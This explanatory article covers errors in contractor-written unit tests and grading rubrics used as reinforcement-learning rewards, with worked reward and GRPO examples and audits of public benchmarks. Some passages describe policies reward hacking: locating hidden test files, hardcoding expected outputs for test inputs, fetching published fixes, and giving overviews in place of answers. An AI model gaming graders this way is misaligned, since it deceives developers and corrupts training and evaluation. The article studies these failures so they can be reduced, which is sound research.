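# Errors in contractor-written unit tests and grading rubrics used as training rewards

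## How tests and rubrics written by hired experts become rewards

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a procedure scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. AI developers use it on models that have already learned to predict text, to make them better at tasks such as programming, answering medical questions and office work. The model being trained is called the policy, one complete attempt is a rollout, and the score is the reward. The reward is the only information the training algorithm receives about how good a rollout was.

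Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026. They describe a task as a prompt together with a grader, which turns an attempt into a score. The grader may be a set of unit tests, short programs that run submitted code on chosen cases and check the results. It may also be a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a second language model, the model judge, marks as met or not met. The environment consists of the files, tools and simulated applications in which the policy works.

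Developers build some tasks themselves and buy others from data vendors, which recruit programmers, doctors, designers and other specialists as contractors. One vendor, Mercor, promises creative professionals in a standing job listing, *Arts & Design Expert*, that their "standards and expertise become the rubric" for leading AI models. Most of what these contractors write is confidential, so outsiders know about grader errors mainly from public benchmarks, crowd-written tests and rubrics written by language models. Error rates measured on these may not apply to contractors' work.

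### A coding task

Suppose a vendor asks a contractor for a bug-fixing task. She picks a hotel-booking repository where the function that counts the nights of a stay gives the wrong answer whenever the stay runs past the end of a month. She writes a short bug report as the prompt, then fixes the function, and her fix becomes the reference solution. Next she writes the tests. Some fail on the broken code and pass on her fix, while others pass on both versions and check that a fix hasn't broken anything else. The policy receives the bug report and the repository but not the tests, which engineers therefore call hidden tests.

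During training, the policy tries to fix the same bug in, say, sixteen separate rollouts, each of which ends with a set of edited files. In the simplest form of unit-test reward, the grader runs the hidden tests on those files and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. DeepSeek-AI used a similar check for programming-competition problems in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), running the model's answers against predefined test cases. It also sampled sixteen rollouts per question.

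### Why rubrics came into use

A program cannot test medical advice by running it. For such questions, developers had long relied on reward models, neural networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. But a model in training could easily raise its predicted score without giving better answers. For that reason, the DeepSeek team did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks. In a later training stage, the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

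In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a middle way between rewards that a program can check and preference-based reward models. They argued that preference-based models learn to reward length, formatting and annotators' habits, and need large numbers of comparisons. The team, at the data vendor Scale AI, gave each prompt its own checklist, had a model judge apply it to every rollout, and used the result as the reward. A unit-test reward is then the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

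On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a policy trained only on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings. The same small model, gpt-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and that evaluation, so part of the gain could reflect its scoring biases. Those biases are a less likely explanation for the gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Language models wrote most of the training rubrics from reference answers. In one comparison, training on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for model-written ones, a difference the team regards as negligible.

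In the same month, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, arrived at much the same idea for everyday instructions. A language model wrote checklists for 130,000 user requests and judged the answers, and the team trained on pairs of better- and worse-scoring answers. Rubrics have since spread to tasks whose answers can be checked exactly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a right-or-wrong reward carries no information about the quality of the reasoning behind an answer. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees similarly said that many code solutions pass the tests, but some are better engineered than others.

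### A medical task

A doctor working for a vendor would write a question, an answer she considers correct, and a list of weighted criteria. Contractors' rubrics rarely become public, so the one below comes from data that Gunjal and colleagues released; GPT-4o wrote it from a reference answer. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours of treatment for severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer advises about 150 at first because correcting the acidosis too fast is harmful. The three answers are invented. The first is careful and complete except for one optional remark, the second gives the right dose with almost no explanation, and the third recommends the full 780 mEq.

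| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Careful answer | Terse answer | Overdose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | 5 | met | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | met | not met → see below | not met |

Those two are the criteria that the rubric labels essential. Five others carry less weight:

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Careful answer | Terse answer | Overdose |
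|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why only partial correction comes first | 4 | met | not met | not met |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 3 | met | not met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | met | not met | met |
| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | 2 | not met | not met | met |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | avoided | present | present |

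The imagined judge gets one verdict wrong because it misses that the three 50 mEq ampoules prescribed in the terse answer add up to the recommended dose of 150 mEq.

The weights and verdicts then collapse into one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Add the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets to the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids, and divide by the sum of all absolute weights:

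$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward always lies between 0 and 1. The absolute values of the weights above sum to 23, so the careful answer earns 21/23 (0.91), the overdose 10/23 (0.43), and the terse answer 5/23 (0.22). If the mistaken verdict were corrected, the terse answer would also earn 10/23. Even a faultless judge would therefore give the terse answer, which has the correct dose, the same score as an answer with a dose five times too large, because the overdose earns points for its explanation.

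HealthBench uses a different formula, described in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). It subtracts points for each negative criterion that an answer triggers and divides the result by the positive points alone, so a bad answer can score below zero. The choice of formula matters little for training because, on any one prompt, the two differ only by a constant shift and scale. The training algorithm described next cancels both, unless the developer first sets negative scores to zero.

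### From scores to a change in the weights

Many developers turn rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The idea is to grade on a curve. The algorithm collects a group of rollouts on the same prompt and asks of each one how far it stands above or below its group. That standing is the advantage, the rollout's reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

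$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four of the sixteen attempts at the booking bug pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each passing rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make the text of the passing rollouts more probable and that of the failing ones less probable. It limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, so if a passing fix includes clumsy, unnecessary steps, the algorithm reinforces them along with the repair.

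The model learns only from score differences within a group. If all sixteen rollouts pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate that with a 10% chance of success per rollout and groups of eight, 43% of groups are uniform. For their own model, which rewrites search queries at the investment company Vanguard, an automatic pass-or-fail reward produced differing scores in only 6.5% of groups, while a blend of retrieval measures and a rubric distilled from the judgments of the company's experts produced them in 44%. Finer scores are a practical advantage of rubrics, but they also let small grading errors affect training in more groups.

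Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies such errors. When one rollout in sixteen passes a hard task, its advantage is +3.87, more than twice what each pass earns when four succeed. If that lone pass is a grading mistake, the mistake receives the largest advantage possible in a group of that size. If fifteen equally good medical answers tie and a sixteenth gains one undeserved point, its advantage is also +3.87, because the division cancels out the size of the difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes the general bias toward questions that nearly every rollout gets right or nearly every rollout gets wrong.

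An error in scoring one rollout also changes the advantages of the others in its group. If the three medical answers form a group and the judge scores them all correctly, the careful answer has an advantage of +1.41 and the other two have −0.71 each. With the judge's one mistake, the advantages become +1.35 for the careful answer, −1.05 for the terse one and −0.30 for the overdose. Training then discourages the terse answer, which gives the right dose, more than three times as strongly as the overdose, even though the overdose's own score is unchanged.

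### False credit, withheld credit and reward hacking

The judge's mistake about the ampoules is a false negative, meaning that it withheld credit from work that deserved it. A false positive is undeserved credit. Unit tests produce both. On the booking bug, one rollout might add a table of month lengths in which February always has 28 days, and this fix would pass if the contractor wrote no test for a leap year. Another rollout might repair the function correctly but fail because it renamed an internal helper that one of the tests calls by its old name. Identifying either kind of error requires a more reliable judgment of what the work deserves than the original grade. Mahmoud and colleagues, who took their rubrics from a public dataset called RubricHub, compare the training judge with a panel of three stronger models, which they call a reference and not the truth.

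In reward hacking, a policy raises its score over many rollouts without doing better at what the task was meant to reward. This can happen even when every criterion is graded correctly. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, policies trained on checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The team responded by adding an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly.

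A policy can exploit a grader's error by accident. For example, it might write code that always gives February 28 days, an ordinary mistake that requires no information about the tests. If the tests don't catch the mistake, the code passes, and the update makes the policy more likely to repeat it. The next group of samples on a similar problem will then contain the mistake more often. After enough rounds, the policy produces the shortcut because it has been rewarded. Sampling and selection are enough to cause this, even if the policy has no representation of the grader.

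A policy seeks out other errors. If it can run commands, it may look for the test files, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models searching for a published solution or opening later versions of the repository that already contain the fix. The update then reinforces searching, which can lead to reward on any task with a similar error.

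A policy can exploit either kind of error when some behaviour it can produce earns more reward than it deserves and more than the rest of its group. An error is harmless if no rollout ever triggers it or, under GRPO, if it adds the same amount to every rollout's reward. The policy also learns less from random errors than from recurring ones. False negatives are less obviously exploitable, but a policy can gain by meeting a pointless requirement, such as keeping the helper's old name.

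Checking the grader against an untrained model's answers finds mostly the errors that the model triggers by accident, and training then pushes the model toward the others. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore measure errors at intervals during training. They count only the criteria for which the model has newly gained credit since the previous check and which all three panel models reject.

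## How the writing is commissioned and where errors enter

A developer orders tasks from a vendor, the vendor recruits contractors to write them, and other contractors review the results. The vendor then delivers a batch to the developer's engineers, who use it to train models. Each group sees only part of this process, and outsiders see even less. They rely on interviews with people in the trade and on reporters who have spoken to contractors, and neither source provides a count of faulty graders.

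Barber and Denain describe the buying side in the most detail. They interviewed 18 unnamed people, nine by call and nine in writing. The answers show how the trade works and what it charges, but they are not enough to estimate an error rate.

### The developer's order

Developers order tasks to address weaknesses in their current models. Dzieza (2026), in an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, interviewed more than 30 workers and described the usual cycle. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists. The chemists write tasks until there are enough for a batch, and then the project stops while the developer checks how the data affects the model. The developer may next order slightly different data, ask only for organic chemists, or order nothing more. If new instructions make each task slower to write, the vendor's cost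 estimate is too low, and the vendor cuts pay or asks people to work faster. A senior employee of a data company told Dzieza that developers sometimes don't know exactly what data they need.

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices said a single task costs $200 to $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and one researcher had seen several between $300,000 and $500,000. The price of a task has to cover the writer, the reviewers and the vendor's margin. At $100 an hour, $1,000 covers at most ten hours of writing and review combined.

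Two founders said that developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task as for non-exclusive use. A vendor can sell a non-exclusive task to several developers, and all of them then receive any error in its grader.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that vendors and developers divide the work between software engineers, who build the environment, and doctors, lawyers or bankers, who design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the reward. The expert who knows what a good tax return looks like therefore often doesn't know which files the model can open. A grader can be wrong because the engineer and the expert each assumed that the other had checked something.

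Vendors also have limited knowledge of how customers use their environments after delivery. Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used the company's environments for reinforcement learning or to collect good transcripts for the model to imitate. The founder said that would be "pretty hard to answer". Reinforcement learning needs a more reliable grader because the score on every rollout affects training, whereas a developer collecting transcripts can pick one good attempt and discard the rest.

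### Recruitment and writing

An AI system interviews Mercor applicants by video, and those hired must install time-tracking software, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026). Advertised rates in the report range from $45 an hour for a video editor to $250 for a dermatologist.

One of Dzieza's interviewees, whom he calls Katya, joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists defining those answers. Each task took several hours. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client", and nobody told her which model she was helping to train or why. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and later cancelled it.

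This secrecy protects the developer's plans, but a contractor who doesn't know how her rubric will be used can't tell how strict to make it. A loose criterion can be acceptable in a checklist for comparing two finished models, even though a policy would exploit it over thousands of training updates. The contractor may see how a current model answers her prompt, but she won't see what the policy does after weeks of training on it.

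Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell. On a later project, Katya still had to write rubrics but also had to find prompts that the model couldn't handle, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. A retail expert was trying to defeat models with requests for inventory dashboards, and her target time fell from eight hours a task to five, then three and a half. She switched off the tracking software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to devise a prompt that they couldn't answer. A television writer who ran over his target times stopped the clock and kept working unpaid, so the vendor's records would have shown the tasks taking less time than they did.

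Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives a similar account from a communications expert on a project for a leading AI developer. The client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and contractors received no pay for tasks that ran over the limit. Guidelines kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks. Some such reports concern work other than grading. Mercor, for example, ended a project that paid $21 an hour for tagging Instagram videos for Meta and offered its thousands of workers the same job at $16. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that projects can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

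These reports document working conditions but do not show that the conditions cause grader errors. None of the reporters compared rushed rubrics with unhurried ones, and people with grievances are more likely to talk to a reporter. The causal link is still a reasonable inference, because a writer short of time will probably skip work that is not visible in the delivered task, such as solving the problem a second time or looking for a correct answer that the rubric would reject.

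Some evidence suggests that writing out full solutions catches mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions written at a workshop, required contributors to write full solutions that played no part in the scoring. In several cases, writing the solution out exposed a mistake in the question's construction and led to a corrected answer.

Contractors' use of chatbots is well documented, but its effect on graders is harder to judge. Vendors forbid it because they are selling human expertise. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, and two said that people had lost their jobs over it. A chatbot-written rubric may share the blind spots of the model it is used to train. However, the HealthBench comparison by Gunjal and colleagues found almost no difference between training on physicians'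 rubrics and training on model-written ones. The retail expert's shortcut seems riskier, since a chatbot that can't solve a problem is unlikely to describe a correct solution accurately.

### Review, and the vendors' case

El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a Mercor project of several hundred people in which a team of 40 writes prompts about fictitious social-work cases, another team reviews the model's responses, and a third supplies further information. Splitting the work lets a vendor produce more, but the reviewers may never speak to the person who chose the case and knows which details matter.

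Cox obtained instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects, the largest of which involve more than ten thousand people. Reviewers are told to look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording or unusually fast completion, without using detection software, and not to tell the writer what raised their suspicions. These checks may help catch cheating, but they do not establish whether the work is correct, since an honest expert can still write a rubric that omits a valid treatment.

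The vendors say they control quality by selecting people carefully and checking their work. Bianet reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. The company told Cox that it hires experts for their judgement, invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report by Gold (2026), adds that Mercor's experts consult a team of others in their field before writing their rubrics. Review by several experts can catch one person's mistake, but it raises the problem of what to do when they disagree. None of these statements includes an error rate for delivered graders, and an acceptance rate measures only how selective the company is.

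People who buy and sell tasks are less confident about quality control. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard, but managing them and doing quality control is hard". A researcher at a newer AI developer wondered how to make sure contractors weren't just using language models. Another founder said making a grader resistant to reward hacking takes many rounds of revision. After a project closes, the vendor may have no easy way to ask the original writer for another revision.

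### Why developers bring the work in-house

One founder told Barber and Denain about "substantially more in-housing" recently. Doing the work in-house saves developers the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential, and in some fields, especially AI research, they already employ the experts. Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI is building its own human-data team to rely less on vendors such as Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and to get more data for the same money. They say xAI has hired its own tutors from the start.

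Confidentiality became urgent after Meta invested in Scale AI in 2025 and hired some of its staff. Several other developers largely stopped buying from Scale to keep Meta from learning what data they wanted most.

These reasons do not include reducing errors, although in-house work could do so. An engineer who can watch the policy's rollouts and talk to whoever wrote a test is well placed to fix it. But contractors may still do the work. Kourabi and Patel describe Feather, OpenAI's internal platform, as a system for handling contractors' data.

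### Why a filter for hard tasks collects broken ones

A policy learns nothing from a task it always passes, so developers want tasks that current models often fail. Vendors pass this demand on by asking contractors for "stumpers", prompts that defeat the model. But a model also fails when the stored answer is wrong, when the prompt omits a necessary fact, or when a test rejects correct work. A vendor that keeps the tasks a model fails will therefore keep nearly all the tasks with these errors.

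Suppose that contractors write 1,000 tasks and 100 of them are broken. A model attempts each task once, failing 95% of the broken tasks and 20% of the sound ones. It fails 95 broken tasks and 180 sound ones, 275 in all, so 35% of the tasks that survive the filter are broken, compared with 10% of those the contractors wrote. In general, if $b$ is the share of broken tasks and the model fails a fraction $f_b$ of the broken and $f_s$ of the sound ones, then

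$$P(\text{broken}\mid\text{failed})=\frac{b\,f_b}{b\,f_b+(1-b)\,f_s}$$

The result depends heavily on how good the model is. With $b$ at 10% and $f_b$ at 95%, it changes as follows:

| Sound tasks that the model fails | Broken tasks among all those it fails |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 5% | 68% |

Contractors who make mistakes at a constant rate will therefore deliver worse batches as models improve. Dzieza spoke to a linguist who had once submitted three or four rubrics a week but by late 2025 was lucky to manage one, because the models could handle almost any obscure theory or language he asked about. A writer in that position has little incentive to check a prompt for mistakes once the model fails it. Many contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* nonetheless revised their questions after reading the models' replies, even when the questions had already met the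 difficulty threshold of at most three correct answers from five models.

The filter keeps graders that withhold deserved credit, because they make the model fail. A grader that accepts almost anything makes its task look easy, so the filter removes it. A grader with a rarely found loophole can also get through, because the model fails most of the time and its occasional passes look like success on a hard problem.

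Developers know that a task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One founder would accept a pass rate of zero only if another annotator had solved the task without seeing the answer.

A minimum pass rate removes tasks whose graders reject everything, but it also discards some good ones. A sound task that the model passes 2% of the time has a 27% chance of producing no success in 64 rollouts, and an 8% chance in 128. A single success also doesn't prove that the grader works, because the model may have found a loophole or made the same mistake as the author. A blind solve is better evidence, but it requires a second expert's time.

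That time may be worth paying for. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds training environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. If broken tasks teach the policy nothing, a batch with 10% broken tasks wastes an average of $240 per task, and one with 35% wastes about $830. The loss is greater if the policy learns something wrong.

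### Audits of expert-written questions

Public benchmarks that experts wrote to be hard for models are the closest available tests of this argument. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, with funding from OpenAI. A program compares the model's answer with a stored one. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow.

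The corrected version appeared on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The 42% covers errors of any severity that led to a change, so it isn't directly comparable with the first review's figure of a third, which counted only fatal errors.

The changelog also gives rough evidence that harder problems do not contain more errors. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems (38%) in Tier 4, the research-level set, and 128 of the 300 (43%) in the easier tiers. This is only weak evidence against the filter argument, because the tiers reflect the difficulty of the mathematics, not whether a model had failed a particular problem.

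Humanity's Last Exam is a closer match, because its organisers selected questions by testing them on models. It has 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions by subject-matter experts in dozens of fields (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Researchers at FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI system that FutureHouse built to search scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later ran its own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

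Ríos traces the errors to the selection rule, but reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify its answer in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The audit doesn't show how much each cause contributed. With the failure rates from the example above, an 8% error rate among submitted questions would produce a 29% error rate among the selected ones. If the models had failed nearly every submission, sound or not, the filter would have changed little and the experts' own error rate would have been close to 29%. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone would have to audit the questions that the organisers rejected because models could answer them.

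*HLE-Verified* (2026) later reviewed the exam more systematically. Experts corrected and rechecked 1,143 of the original 2,500 questions (46%). Language models supplied evidence, but the experts made the decisions. The team put flawed questions from fields without firm standards of correctness into a separate uncertain group. A revision could change parts of a question other than its answer, so the 46% is not a rate of wrong answers.

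These audits show that a large share of very hard questions can contain errors even after experts write and review them. They don't measure the error rate in contractors' training tasks, many of which are easier to check and some of which get less scrutiny than a famous benchmark. They also don't cover unit tests, which auditors have examined in the coding benchmark SWE-bench, or rubrics, where one task may contain a dozen judgements that could each be wrong.

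The organisers in Leipzig sent every question that all the models had failed back to its author for another review, as a precaution against the filter. This singles out the questions most likely to be broken, but it relies on authors to find mistakes they have already missed once.

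## Unit tests that accept wrong work or reject correct work

Unit tests check only chosen cases, while a prompt usually describes what the code should do with any input. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a coding task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Tests that are too weak accept wrong solutions (false positives), and tests that are too strict reject correct ones (false negatives). One set of tests can do both, for example if it requires the exact wording of an error message but never checks the calculation.

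### Why a few examples cannot fix a specification

Suppose a contractor writes the prompt "return the second-largest distinct number in a list" and three tests. The list [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [10, 4, 8, 6] should give 8, and [5, 9] should give 5. One rollout's code sorts the list and returns the second-last item, which passes all three tests. But for [7, 7, 2], it returns 7 instead of 2, because the sorted list is [2, 7, 7]. The contractor's reference solution removes duplicates before sorting. The two programs give different answers only when the largest number is repeated, and none of her tests include such a list.

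Coverage is how much of a program, or of its required behaviour, the tests exercise. The usual measure, line coverage, is the share of the program's lines that run during testing. The faulty code has 100% line coverage because its single line runs every time, but line coverage can't reveal a missing line, such as one that removes duplicates. A reward needs tests that cover behaviour, so that each mistake a policy is likely to make changes the answer on at least one test input.

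Choosing such inputs takes thought. The list [7, 2, 2] contains a duplicate, but the faulty code still correctly returns 2. Only a repeated maximum exposes the bug. If a wrong program fails on a share $p$ of all inputs, then $n$ tests picked independently at random will all miss the error with probability

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

In random lists of five whole numbers from 1 to 100, the maximum repeats about 2.5% of the time. Three random tests would therefore miss the bug 93% of the time, and 105 would miss it 7% of the time. A careful tester can catch the bug with one test, because the word "distinct" in the prompt suggests trying a repeated maximum.

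No finite set of tests can rule out every wrong program, because a program can always store the tested inputs and their answers in a table and return wrong answers for everything else. Tests still work in practice because an untrained policy is much more likely to attempt a general solution than to write such a table.

Adding tests can also make a grader too strict. If a prompt asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, it may not specify what to do when there isn't one, as in [7, 7]. The contractor's solution might raise an error, while another programmer's might return an empty value. If the contractor adds a test that requires the error without stating that requirement in the prompt, the grader will reject reasonable solutions that return an empty value.

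### Crowd-written tests: MBPP

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) describes Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python tasks collected at Google Research. For each task, a crowdworker with a basic knowledge of Python wrote a short problem statement, a function that solves it, and three test cases. The statement had to be clear enough for a person to turn it into code without asking questions, and the worker's solution had to pass the three tests. The second requirement catches typing errors, but a worker who misunderstands a problem can make the same mistake in both the solution and the tests.

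One of the published tasks is to find the smallest missing element in a sorted array. None of its three tests includes an array with repeated numbers, and the model's program passes all three. The program keeps a counter, which starts at zero in these tests, and adds one whenever the next number in the array is no larger than the counter. On [0, 0, 0, 5], it counts every zero and returns 3, although 1 is missing. This is a bug if the array may contain duplicates, but the one-sentence prompt doesn't specify whether it may.

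Most of the faults that Austin and colleagues found in the tasks were unclear or unexpected requirements. One prompt asked for the number of squares in a rectangle, but a grid of two by three cells contains six squares if only single cells count and eight if larger squares do too. Some reference solutions converted a decimal result to a whole number before returning it, and the tests compared whole numbers. The team edited and checked 426 tasks by hand. On 100 tasks that appear in both versions, model performance rose from 63% to 79% after the editing, so a good part of the apparent failure came from the tasks. The prompts included each task's three tests, so the model could work out some of the missing details, which a policy graded by hidden tests would have to guess.

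The extended version, MBPP+, has an average of 105.4 tests per task, compared with 3.1 in the original, according to Zhang (2026) in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The additional tests come from EvalPlus, a program that generates test inputs automatically. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) applied EvalPlus to HumanEval, a set of handwritten programming problems, and found a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted. However, a program that passes the original tests and fails the extended ones may still be correct. When Zhang trained small models on MBPP's original tests and checked each such program, only about half were wrong in the main experiment.

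In MBPP, weak tests arose even though one person wrote the prompt, solution and tests for each problem. The writers had only basic Python skills and were told to supply three tests, so the figures provide little evidence about professional programmers working for a data vendor.

### Tests borrowed from open-source projects

Most of the evidence on larger tasks is based on SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses tests from real software projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. A programmer later resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed code change that usually includes new tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the change, and the project's new and old tests serve as the hidden tests.

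Those tests often check for details that the issue omits. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with specific wording that they agreed on in a discussion the model can't see. A model fails if it makes the setting work as the user expected.

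For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had professional developers screen existing tasks rather than write new tests. The 93 developers, who had Python experience and had passed a qualifying test, reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3. The reviewers marked 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

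The strictest-reviewer rule inflates these percentages. If each reviewer independently objected to 10% of sound tasks, the rule would discard 27% of them. OpenAI accepted losing sound tasks because it wanted the remaining ones to be solvable. The review was much less thorough about tests that accept wrong work, since reviewers could report easily gamed tests only in a free-text field for other problems.

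### The two audits of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on 138 of the 500 screened tasks, those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

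- In 35.5%, the tests enforced particular details of the implementation. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. Solutions that work but use another name fail before a single test runs.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. A pull request to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three separate issues, but the prompt contained only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.
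- The remaining 5.1% had assorted faults.

The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500. The share for the whole benchmark is at least that high, since the audit skipped the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The number is also high given that these tasks had already passed a review designed to remove such faults. A reviewer who reads the reference solution alongside the tests can easily confirm that the two match without thinking of a different correct solution.

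OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) as a replacement. Scale AI built the benchmark, and 731 of its tasks are public. Its tests also come from the histories of software projects, but people rewrote the problem statements and added a list of requirements based on what the tests check. Where necessary, they also listed the function and class names that the tests use, which should prevent the `get_annotation` problem. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

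In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had examined the prompts, tests and models' attempts for the 731 tasks and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI then reviewed these 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were broken. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task, forming an opinion from the prompt, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

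The audit sorted the faults into four types. Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify, and underspecified prompts omit requirements that a model couldn't reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass. Misleading prompts point toward behaviour that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one such task, from the OpenLibrary project, in which the prompt called for one space and the hidden test required two.

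The two reviews differed most on low coverage. For 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, it was the label engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1%, or 30 tasks, in the agents' review. Low coverage is harder to notice than excessive strictness, because a sensible solution that fails leaves an error message, while a wrong solution that passes leaves the reviewer to imagine the missing test. Neither review rechecked the 445 tasks the filter had cleared. Since the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, it may have missed tasks whose tests accept wrong work.

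### What contracted engineers found in the same tasks

Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI, later reviewed all 731 tasks with 23 contracted engineers, who spent 404 hours on the work. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the set. This is much higher than OpenAI's estimate because it includes any change to a task's own files. For 247 tasks, the main fault was in the grading set-up or the environment. Some graders listed a whole test file as required, so an unrelated failure in that file could make a correct solution fail. Others couldn't apply the hidden tests because a correct solution had edited the same data file, which caused 44 attempts by two models to fail.

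In 141 tasks, the tests required something missing from the instructions. In another 15, the instructions and tests contradicted each other, and 34 had insufficient tests. These three groups total 190 tasks, or 26% of the set. That is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agents, although the two teams' categories don't match exactly.

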